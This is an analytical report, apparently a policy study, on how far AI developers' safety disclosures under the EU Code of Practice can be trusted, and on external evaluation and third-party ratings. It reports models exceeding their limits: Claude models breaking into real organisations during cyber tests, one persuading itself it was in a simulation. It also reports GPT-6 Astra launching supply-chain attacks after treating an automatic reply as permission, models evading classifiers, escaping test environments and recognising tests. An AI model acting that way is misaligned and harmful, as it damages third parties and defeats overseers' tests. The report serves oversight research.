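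Publishing the result for each question would help even more. Suppose two models answer 60 and 55 of the same 100 questions correctly. If the first model got the same 55 right as the second, plus five more, a sign test on the questions where they differ gives p ≈ 0.06, which is fairly strong evidence for such a small gap. If instead the first model alone got 25 questions right and the second alone got 20, the totals would be the same but p would be about 0.55. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a system card gives only the two percentages. For dangerous subjects, developers could publish question numbers and results without the questions.

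The AI Office is better placed than the public to compare developers' results, because Measure 7.3 of the Code entitles it to the methods and all the relevant results in the Model Report. But it cannot put those results on a common scale when the companies used different tasks, harnesses and thresholds. To do so, it would have to persuade them to run a shared test or have someone test the models directly.

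## Whether a disclosure is true, complete and current

Having every developer run the same test under the same conditions would be of little use if a company misreported its score or published only the tests that went well. A disclosure can fail because a statement is false, something material is missing, or the model or its use has changed since publication. Readers can catch some failures of each kind from documents alone.

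| Failure | What a reader can detect | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Contradictions within a card or between documents; figures that do not add up | A false result that the developer reports consistently |
| Material omission | An unanswered question in the codebook; a percentage without a total | A test or incident that outsiders have never heard of |
| Outdated statement | A new entry in a change log; a different model version; a later announcement about safeguards | An unannounced change to a filter; a method of attack that nobody has published |

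### Contradictions and missing denominators

When two statements contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but a reader often cannot tell which. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described the alignment risk (the risk of serious harm from a model's own misaligned actions) as both "low" and "very low", and only the company could say which it meant. An outsider would have had little chance of finding the grading error that Anthropic corrected in the same card, because checking the grading required the records of the test runs.

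Missing denominators are easier to spot. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored "completions" (single responses by the model). Without the total number of completions, a reader can't tell how many cases that is. It would be fewer than 100 in a million completions, but could be almost 100,000 in a billion. The share of tasks affected could also be higher than 0.01%. If a typical task took 200 completions and each bad one fell in a different task, it would be 2%.

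OpenAI's corresponding figure for GPT-6 Astra has a clearer denominator. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that a simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, or about 6 per 10,000. The two companies' figures do not show whose model misbehaves more often, because one is based on responses and the other on tasks.

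### What silence reveals

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued, in separate papers, that a seller who can prove a product's quality cannot hide a bad result by staying silent. Suppose five developers have tested their safeguards and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and buyers know that each has a score. If nobody published, buyers would assume the average of 50 for every model, so the developers with 90 and 70 would gain by publishing. Buyers would then expect an average of 30 from the three silent developers, so the one with 50 would publish too. The last two would average 20, so the developer with 30 would publish. Only the developer with 10 would have nothing to gain, and buyers could infer its score from its silence.

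The argument needs several conditions:

- the developer has the result, and readers know that it does;
- readers can check a published result, so lying does not pay;
- publishing costs nothing;
- readers notice the silence and assume the worst;
- everyone agrees on which results are good.

System cards often fail the first condition. Anthropic says it may skip laborious studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, when a model does not advance the frontier of capability. It then has no result to disclose. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the possibility of having no result is enough to stop the chain of disclosures, because a company with a bad result can pass for one with no result.

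Publishing also has drawbacks, even when the results are favorable. Anthropic withholds, "for competitive reasons", most of its internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, although these measures support its conclusion that Opus 5 stays below the company's threshold for automated AI research. The security company Irregular keeps the tasks in one of its tests private so that they do not enter training data. A developer may also leave out details of a safeguard because attackers could use them.

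Readers do not always agree on what counts as good news. A high score on a test of hacking ability worries a regulator but may attract customers who want the model to find weaknesses in their own software. A company that omits the result might therefore be hiding either a dangerous capability or a disappointing product.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these other explanations weaken the inference. Suppose 20 of 100 models would fail a certain safety test. Developers run it on 50 models, of which 40 pass and 10 fail. The other 50 go untested, though 10 of them would also fail. The developers of the 10 models that failed withhold their results, and so do the developers of 4 models that passed, for reasons of confidentiality. Of the 64 models without a published result, 20 would fail. The chance that a silent developer's model would fail is therefore 31%, compared with 20% for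 all models. If every developer had run the test and withheld only failures, the chance would be 100%.

An omission from a system card is therefore a reason to ask the developer about it, but rarely enough to support a finding. An omission from a Model Report is stronger evidence, because the Code requires all the relevant results there and competitive secrecy does not justify leaving one out. A direct question from the AI Office, with penalties for a misleading answer, rules out most of the remaining innocent explanations.

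### How much a favourable report is worth

A favourable report is evidence of compliance only to the extent that compliant developers issue one more often than non-compliant developers do. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 80 of 100 models meet a standard, which gives prior odds of 4 to 1, and that 95% of compliant developers and 60% of non-compliant developers publish a clean self-report. Non-compliant developers may do so without lying, because they chose easy tests or overlooked a problem.

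| | Clean self-report | Pass in an independent test |
|---|---|---|
| 80 compliant models | 76 | 76 |
| 20 non-compliant models | 12 | 4 |
| Share of these models that comply | 76 of 88 (86%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |

The self-report multiplies the prior odds of 4 to 1 by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, giving odds of 6.3 to 1. This raises the probability that the model complies only from 80% to 86%. The independent test in the last column, which 20% of non-compliant models pass, multiplies the prior odds by 4.75 and raises the probability to 95%.

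An unfavourable self-report is much more informative than a favourable one. In the example, 4 compliant and 8 non-compliant developers fail to issue a clean report, so the probability that such a developer is compliant drops from 80% to 33%. A company's admission of a problem therefore deserves more weight than its reassurance, since it had an incentive to leave the problem out.

The result depends on the 60% figure, and nobody knows its true value. If fear of penalties halved it to 30%, a clean self-report would raise the probability to about 93%. If it were 90%, the probability after a clean report would be 81%, so the report would be almost worthless.

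### What Anthropic's cards left out before 30 July

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional network. The test prompt stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment belonging to Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had left the connection open.

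Anthropic had published several system cards since the first of these incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest incidents |
| 9 June | Card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5: alignment risk "very low" in the main text |
| 30 June | Card for Sonnet 5: "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face |
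| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its own tests, sees signs of internet access and stops all cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies all three incidents; card for Opus 5: "very low" |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| 30 July | Public disclosure |
| September | Card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1: "low rather than very low" |

The three models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. Anthropic gives only the month of the earliest incidents, so they may have happened before or after that release.

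Anthropic writes that neither it nor Irregular knew of the misconfiguration until July. If so, Anthropic was honest in the June cards, but the cards were incomplete because the evidence was already in its files. Anthropic concedes that a more thorough review of transcripts or network logs could have revealed the problem sooner.

The card of 24 July is a harder case. As it stood on 25 July, its executive summary, alignment risk update and cybersecurity chapter did not mention the incidents or the halt to cyber evaluations. Some people at Anthropic knew of both by the date on the card, though the people who wrote it may not have. Anthropic had good reason to warn the affected organisations before going public, but it could have disclosed that it had paused its cyber evaluations for a review without naming anyone.

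Anthropic's later judgement implies that the incidents were material to its risk estimates. In September, it raised its estimate of alignment risk and gave the incident disclosures as the reason for its greater uncertainty, which means that the "very low" in the earlier cards was reached without relevant evidence. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, since the models had wrong information about where they were. It also stresses that the research model, the most recent of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Opus 4.7, however, continued after recognising a real system.

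No reading of the cards could have uncovered these incidents. Anthropic found them in 6 of 141,006 test runs, and the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. The five random samples per evaluation in a Model Report would almost certainly have missed all six runs. A random sample would need about 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Anthropic found the incidents by searching specifically for signs of internet access, which it did only after another company had disclosed a similar problem.

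The Code gives the AI Office another route to such information. Under Measure 9.3, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. If these incidents qualified, the deadline fell on 29 July, the day before the public post. Anthropic does not mention a report to the AI Office in the post, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the regulator knew first.

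Anthropic's statement about when it learned of the misconfiguration would be coded "asserted" on the scale used earlier. Irregular began an investigation, but it was examining its own environment. The review that Anthropic was discussing with METR would be stronger evidence because it was to include access to all the transcripts.

### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

Four weeks after the Astra card appeared, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results that seemed to contradict OpenAI's account of the model. In its safety overview, OpenAI describes Astra as more responsible than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that, in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls.

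AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI looked for supply-chain attacks on targets outside the scope of the task. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

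| Model | Serious flags in OpenAI's simulation, as reported by Socket | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | None |

Astra had about half as many flags as Sol in OpenAI's test, but its attack rate in AISI's test was about 4.6 times Sol's. The difference in AISI's test is unlikely to be due to chance. AISI's percentages are consistent with 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If those were the counts, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

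Both accounts can be true, because the settings differ. OpenAI measured behaviour in ordinary work, while AISI put the model in a security test and removed a layer of protection. Socket rightly concludes that OpenAI's results show Astra behaved better in the settings tested, but do not establish that it will respect limits everywhere. Astra received fewer flags overall than Sol but, as Socket points out, searched for credentials more often, which shows that a total can improve while one kind of misbehaviour gets worse.

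Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to define the permitted targets more clearly. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour, so AISI's figure is not an estimate of how often customers will see it. AISI's result is the more useful of the two for a regulator assessing what the model might do if those safeguards failed.

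### New evidence about an old model

A card can become outdated even if the developer doesn't change the model. On 1 December, three months after Astra's release, AISI published results from a new simulated company network built without a planted route for attackers. Astra took over the research part of the network in every run it completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while Sol failed every time.

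Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts. It says only that the original Astra succeeded in every run it finished. Without the number of unfinished runs, a reader cannot calculate the original model's success rate. If the original Astra had finished 6 of 12 runs, it would have succeeded in half of its attempts.

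The test had other limits. The network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. But AISI also saw novel behaviour in these models, and so believes their capabilities probably exceed what it has shown. It also says that a larger budget or better software around the model could improve the results.

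The December results do not make OpenAI's September card false, since they fit OpenAI's earlier decision to put Astra in its highest risk class for cybersecurity. But anyone relying only on the September test scores would have had an outdated picture of what the model could do without its safeguards.

Under the Code, new evidence can require a signatory to update its Model Report, whereas no such rule applies to system cards. Samwald and colleagues list possible grounds for an update, including better methods of evaluation, new tools for the model, changes in how people use it, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model "or a similar model". A serious incident involving one company's model can therefore oblige another company to update its report.

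Some developers keep their cards current. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5, Anthropic changed the safeguard that limits the model's help with building rival AI systems, rewrote the relevant passages and recorded the change. But readers learn of such changes only if the developer reports them.

### When a model recognises the test

An honest tester can still get a misleading result if the model detects that it is being tested. Simulations contain clues, such as invented company names, unusually small networks or a hidden "flag" to retrieve. A model that detects the test from these clues may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging.

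Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse, because it may do things there that it would refuse to do to real people. During one of the July incidents, Mythos 5 reasoned that its planned attack would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026, and went ahead. AISI's 29.2% for Astra could therefore be too high or too low if Astra recognised the simulation. AISI calls this the main limitation of its results. After reviewing transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI still considers it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

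Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this finds only some of the cases in which the model is aware of the test. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of evaluations and did not always put it into words. OpenAI likewise concludes from its tests of Astra that auditors need techniques beyond reading the model's chain of thought.

Anthropic found that Opus 5 showed elevated awareness of being tested, though less than some other recent models. Anthropic's main precaution was to test the model in real computing environments, using the company's own code and situations drawn from real sessions. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that the model's awareness significantly undermined the company's conclusions. This is plausible, but Anthropic is assessing its own test.

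Independent testing protects against a biased tester, but not against a model that detects the test. In the earlier example, only 20% of non-compliant models passed the independent test. If half of the non-compliant models detected the test and behaved perfectly throughout, their pass rate would rise to 60% (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20%). A pass would then raise the probability of compliance to 86%, the same as the developer's self-report did.

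One remedy is to try to locate the signal inside the model that corresponds to "this is a test", suppress it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a section on such experiments. An outsider can repeat them only with far more access than an ordinary customer has.

### External evaluation and its exceptions

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to the company's own tests. Samwald and colleagues allow two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. Opus 5 illustrates how fine that judgement can be: on Anthropic's index of general capability it scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, with widely overlapping margins of error. (Anthropic used external testers for Opus 5 anyway.)

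The second exception applies if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable while few organisations can do the work, but a company may also fail to find an evaluator because it offers poor terms. The AI Office would need to see the terms of the offer as well as proof of the search.

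#### Levels of access

What an evaluator can find depends on what the company lets it see. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, distinguish four levels:

- with black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs;
- with grey-box access, it can also see some of the model's internals, such as the activity of its artificial neurons or the probabilities behind each word;
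- with de facto white-box access, it can run any procedure on the model indirectly, without being able to copy it;
- with white-box access, it has everything.

An evaluator with black-box access can try to provoke harmful answers, but needs deeper access to look for a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave or to check how further training affects its safety. Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box testing to biology without a microscope and argue that external evaluators of advanced models should have more access. AISI's work on Astra shows that outsiders can make important discoveries by observing a model's behaviour, especially when the developer switches off the safeguards. Deeper access matters most when the evaluator suspects that the behaviour is misleading.

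Under the Code, evaluators should receive "adequate" access, which can include, as appropriate, access to the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code does not set a minimum level of access for each risk, so readers learn little from a card's mention of "external testing" unless the card also specifies the level of access.

#### Time

Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. METR had ten for Opus 5.5. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports that one contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 100 hours trying to defeat the safeguards and completed one of the test tasks, using a technique that Anthropic does not expect to work widely. Another contractor, 10a Labs, spent around 16 hours and completed none. That is only about two working days for one person, although hours worked are not directly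 comparable with days of access.

Tests that are too short or include too few attempts can produce false reassurance. Half of Astra's completed runs on AISI's new network took longer than 42.6 hours, so a tester who stopped every run after a day would have recorded most of them as failures. A third tester, Gray Swan, ran an automated attack on Opus 5's safeguards 150 times per task without success. If the attempts were independent, that result would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 2% per attempt. With a 2% chance of success each time, an attacker who made 500 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

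#### Payment and independence

Appendix 3.5 does not specify who pays the evaluator. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and free from its control in reaching conclusions. A single paid contract need not create financial dependence, but a firm that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet the definition. The Code does not limit how much of an evaluator's income may come from one developer. Government institutes such as AISI avoid the problem of fees, but they too rely on developers for early access.

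An evaluator that wants access to a company's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if it is not paid. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports sharp improvements in the model's hacking ability and also thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing, which it says made a thorough evaluation possible. The thanks may be entirely deserved, and they do not show that Irregular softened its findings.

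Measure 3.5 adds a second group of evaluators after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer". A signatory chooses these evaluators but must publish its selection criteria. It may not train the model on their tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules.

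#### Control of publication

One of those rules is the company's procedure for disclosing weaknesses responsibly. The Code does not let the company use that procedure to delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, or about 42 calendar days, except in exceptional cases, such as when publishing a finding would itself increase the risk. Anthropic published the Opus 5 card 60 days before it released Opus 5.5, so a finding about Opus 5 could have stayed private for about 70% of that time.

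Available reports on evaluations before release go to the AI Office with the Model Report, and the public may see a summary or nothing.

The Opus 5 card shows why it matters to quote an evaluator verbatim. Anthropic writes in the executive summary that the model's cyber capabilities "fall short of Mythos 5". Later, the card quotes AISI, which judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks. Opus 5 completed one simulated attack in 8 of 10 attempts. Both statements can be true because Anthropic's tests covered other skills, and the gap between the models was largest in turning software flaws into working attacks. A paraphrase of AISI's findings could easily have lost the difference between the two assessments. However, AISI tested an earlier snapshot of Opus 5, so its findings do not exactly describe the released model.

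### The case for confidentiality

Developers have serious reasons to limit what they publish and who gets access to their models. Detailing a safeguard's weak points would help attackers. Test questions lose their value once they are public, and transcripts of a break-in can expose the victims, which is why Anthropic planned to release only one lightly redacted transcript at first. Access to a model's internals also creates opportunities to steal or manipulate the model, which Tlaie and Farrell treat as major risks even though they favour such access.

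The usual reply is that companies can keep information from the public and still share it with the regulator or a vetted evaluator. The AI Office receives the Model Report under a duty of confidentiality, and the Code requires evaluators to have proper information security. Tlaie and Farrell suggest protected computing environments, supervised work on the company's premises and contracts with confidentiality clauses, though in March 2025 they considered on-site evaluation unfeasible for the time being. They also point out that, under other EU laws, auditors of the largest online platforms can demand access to source code, and outside bodies review the algorithms in high-risk medical devices.

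External testing can cause harm. The July incidents involved a partner's test environment, and AISI has also had a failure in its own testing. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare two simulated networks, with live internet access enabled so that the models could download tools. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulation. The instructions had not explained how the models could and could not use the internet, which AISI considers a possible cause. On 1 October, AISI published an account of its security improvements and the work that remained.

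These failures are a reason to strengthen containment, but not to keep outsiders away, because the models that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from one of OpenAI's internal tests. AISI also published an account of its incident, which a developer's internal testers may not be free to do.

Outsiders find it harder to assess a claim that information was withheld for competitive reasons, because they cannot tell whether it is a trade secret or an embarrassing result. Anthropic, for example, keeps private its measures of how fast AI is accelerating its research. A workable compromise would be to let an independent evaluator inspect the figures and publish only whether they support the company's conclusion.

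## Ratings and classifications of disclosures by third parties

Because few outsiders see a developer's confidential figures, the universities and nonprofits that rate AI companies work mostly from system cards, safety frameworks and company websites, sometimes supplemented by a questionnaire. They condense the documents of many companies into a result that a journalist, an investor or an official can take in quickly.

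### Checklists, scores, grades and findings of adherence

The same documents can yield four kinds of result, which involve different amounts of judgement.

| Result | Question it answers | Invented example | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Do the documents contain this item? | "The developer names the owner of its data centre" | Sorts text |
| Score | How many items do they contain, after weighting? | 62 out of 100 | Sorts text and ranks the items by importance |
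| Grade | How good are the company's practices? | B− | Safety judgement |
| Finding of adherence | Did the company do what a rule requires? | "The company skipped a test that its framework requires" | Legal judgement if the rule is a law; otherwise a judgement about company policy |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of twelve developers by topic without scoring them, which makes it close to a pure checklist. Grading requires much more interpretation. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes a way to grade such policies, but warns that graders have to make a number of judgement calls and may find it hard to tell the rubric's six quality levels apart.

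Judging whether a company adhered to its commitments usually requires facts about what happened inside the company. An outsider can tell from public documents only if the required act is itself public. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that xAI committed in its safety framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. If xAI had promised to run a test and keep the result private, nobody outside the company could have known whether it ran the test.

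### Four ratings and their methods

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, giving one point for each "yes". Of these questions, 34 concern the data, labour and computing behind a company's main model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and the company's policies. The index, led from Stanford University, has appeared three times since 2023.

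Companies earn a point only by disclosing specific information. To get the point for reproducible risk tests, for instance, a company must publish the code and prompts, and only IBM did. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14. The paper gives two scores each for Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31), but only the higher ones fit the published average.

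The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety practices as well as disclosure. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies and graded each company from A to F in six areas. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades and kept the individual grades confidential. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

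SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, rates safety frameworks, not system cards. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 51%.

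In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) automated the whole process. For each item on a list, their software searches the web for documentation of a model and passes what it finds to three language models. Each labels the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label becomes the rating. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3. The paper's text refers to 23 items on the list, but the published table has 36.

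According to Mamirov and colleagues, leading developers scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Information on deceptive behaviour was worth 4 points per model, or 200 points across the 50 models. The models lost 148 of those points because information was missing, so they earned 26% of the available credit.

The four ratings place xAI very differently:

| Rating | What the raters assess | Result for xAI |
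|---|---|---|
| Stanford index | Disclosure of 100 items | 14 out of 100, joint last of 13 |
| AI Safety Index | Safety practices | F (0.65 on a scale up to 4.3), seventh of nine |
| SaferAI's ratings | Commitments in the safety framework | 16%, joint eighth of 12 |
| AI Transparency Atlas | Completeness of public documentation | About 80%, in the leading group |

### Why xAI scored 14 in one rating and about 80 in another

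The Stanford index and the Atlas are the most similar of the four, since both measure how much a company discloses, but they weight topics very differently. The Atlas gives 49% of its points to dangerous capabilities, safety tests and risk mitigation, while the closest sections of the Stanford index, on risks and mitigations, have 10 of its 100 points. The Stanford index gives 34 points to data, computing and other resources, of which xAI earned one. The Atlas gives about 20% to training data, hardware, software and energy.

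The raters must also have reached different answers, because the difference in weights alone cannot explain the gap. xAI received none of Stanford's ten points for risks and mitigations. If those sections had carried 49% of the total, as in the Atlas, xAI could have scored at most 51%.

One difference between the two assessments is the choice of xAI model. Wan and colleagues assessed Grok 3, xAI's main model in May 2025. In their review of leading developers' documentation, Mamirov and colleagues used the model card for Grok 4.1, which xAI published that November. They describe the card as concentrating on refusals, resistance to attacks and dual-use risks, which earn many points in the Atlas. They do not specify which xAI models went into the company's average of about 80%, so the effect of the newer card is uncertain.

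The two ratings can also score the same text differently. Suppose an xAI card describes a test of how easily users can get around a model's safeguards, and gives the result. In the Atlas, that could earn the "detailed" label and all 4 points for the item. In the Stanford index, it could help earn the single point for evaluating risks before release, but it would earn nothing for reproducibility unless xAI also published the code and prompts.

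Some questions in Stanford's index have no counterpart in the Atlas. The index has 19 questions on how people use the model, its impact, and monitoring after release, and xAI scored zero on all of them. Most of xAI's 14 points came from basic release information, such as terms of use, and from policies on acceptable use and model behaviour.

Finally, a web search can return a page that covers another version of the model or that the developer did not write, and a language model may give credit for it. Measuring how much each cause contributes would require scoring the same xAI model on the same date with both codebooks.

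#### Compliance with which law?

Mamirov and colleagues used Annex IV of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, as their legal baseline. General-purpose models come under Annex XI. Although the percentages are labelled "compliance", a score of 80% therefore does not mean that xAI meets 80% of its duties under Articles 53 and 55.

The Atlas gives one point for energy use, which Annex XI includes, but four for child safety tests and two for tests for sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its users), neither of which Annex XI names. Because the Annex XI documentation does not have to be public, a company could score 100% in the Atlas with an incomplete file for the AI Office, or score very little with a complete one.

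The Stanford results show a similar problem with reading legal meaning into a score. Companies that had signed the Code of Practice, including xAI, which signed only part of it, averaged 45 points, compared with about 34 for the others. Without IBM, the signatories' average falls to 38, so IBM accounts for most of the gap. Wan and colleagues believe the Code appeared too late to influence the scores.

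### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose two careful readers code two developers' disclosures and agree on every answer. Developer A discloses 80% of the items on training data and computing but only 30% of those on safety tests. Developer B discloses 40% of the first group and 60% of the second.

| | Training data and computing | Safety tests | Total, weighted 60/40 | Total, weighted 25/75 |
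|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 80% | 30% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Developer B | 40% | 60% | 48% | 55% |

Developer A leads by 12 points with the first set of weights and trails by 12.5 with the second, although both companies' disclosures are unchanged. They tie when data and computing count for 3/7 (about 43%) of the total. A rater who published only the totals would hide the ranking's dependence on the weights.

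Weighting every question equally is also a choice, because topics with more questions count for more. The Stanford index gives one point per question and has 12 questions on how companies acquire data and 5 on risks, so data acquisition counts for more than twice as much as risks.

Some rankings are much harder to reverse. In the Stanford index, Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35. OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic did not, for its bug bounty and its data deletion policy. The companies shared OpenAI's other 33 points, so Anthropic had 13 that OpenAI lacked. OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if its two questions counted for more than those 13 combined. Readers can check how secure a lead is in this way when the rater publishes every answer.

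### What third parties can contribute

Ratings cover more companies than a regulator could examine closely, and they cost little. The Atlas costs under six cents per model, so scanning 1,000 models would cost less than $60. Even an error-prone scan can save officials work if they use it only to decide what to read first.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 providers have not published a summary of their training content. A program correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, or 45 providers. Officials then have to check 135 providers instead of 1,000, and two-thirds of the flags are correct. The program misses 10 providers, so officials cannot assume that an unflagged provider has published a summary.

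Repeated ratings can also show what companies have stopped publishing. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named none in 2025. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but withheld it in 2025. The average score also fell from 58 to 41, but this is weaker evidence of declining openness because Wan and colleagues changed which companies they rated and made some questions stricter. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same.

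The Future of Life Institute explicitly intends its AI Safety Index to create public pressure that counters commercial incentives, by making companies' practices visible and comparable. The press reports the grades, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the July edition. But the pressure appears to have limits. According to the institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, despite three previous editions of the index.

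There is better evidence that ratings can get companies to disclose particular facts. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research on 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their model weights. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they protected them. In the 2025 Stanford index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their measures, partly because the raters' questions had led some of them to publish new information. The samples differ, so the figures do not show exactly how much disclosure improved.

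### Where ratings can mislead

A rating based on documents favors companies that write them well. IBM, for example, scored 95 points in the Stanford index, and almost every answer it submitted followed the format of the examples that Wan and colleagues had supplied. The answers may all be true and useful, but the score partly reflects how well IBM completed the form.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a similar weakness, since a company with strong internal practices but a short framework may score lower than one that promises much and does little. The researchers rate whether a commitment is present, not whether it is well designed, so a company can earn credit for a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

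SaferAI's researchers read only the frameworks and could not observe any implementation. News reports can easily omit this limitation. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explained that a score of 100% meant a company had implemented its mitigation measures in an exemplary way, which is similar to the wording of SaferAI's own scale.

#### Dependence on companies' replies

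Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 Stanford index and averaged 54 points. Wan and colleagues prepared reports for the other six from public sources, and those companies averaged 25. Part of this gap may be because open companies are more willing to take part. On six questions that depend only on what a company has already released, the first group averaged 4.6 points and the second 3.5. This gap is proportionally smaller, which suggests that writing the report also raises the score.

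A company's reply about its testing can be impossible to check. In an evidence sheet for an earlier edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute listed companies' information about external testing alongside the requirements of the Code. xAI had answered that outsiders tested Grok 4 for more than five weeks with access to a version without safeguards, but it did not name them. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported a maximum of two to three weeks of continuous access and named nine testers, including METR, which published its own report. A rating based only on the number of weeks would rank xAI higher, although OpenAI's answer is much easier to verify.

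xAI was not among the five companies that answered the survey for the July 2026 edition, and its grade fell from D to F. Its practices may have got worse, but the experts also had less information from the company.

#### Opinions and ties to companies

The 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index include whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute organised. The experts also consider military uses of AI, which the AI Act largely excludes from its scope. An advocacy organisation can reasonably grade companies on all of this, but a regulator cannot treat the result as a measure of compliance. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly notes that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

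The Future of Life Institute sometimes comes close to a legal conclusion. A key finding of its *AI Safety Index* (December 2025 edition) was that companies' practices fell below emerging standards such as the EU's Code of Practice. The reviewers may well have been right that practices fell short on independent oversight or measurable thresholds. But to find that a particular signatory had broken the Code, they would usually have needed its confidential Framework and Model Report.

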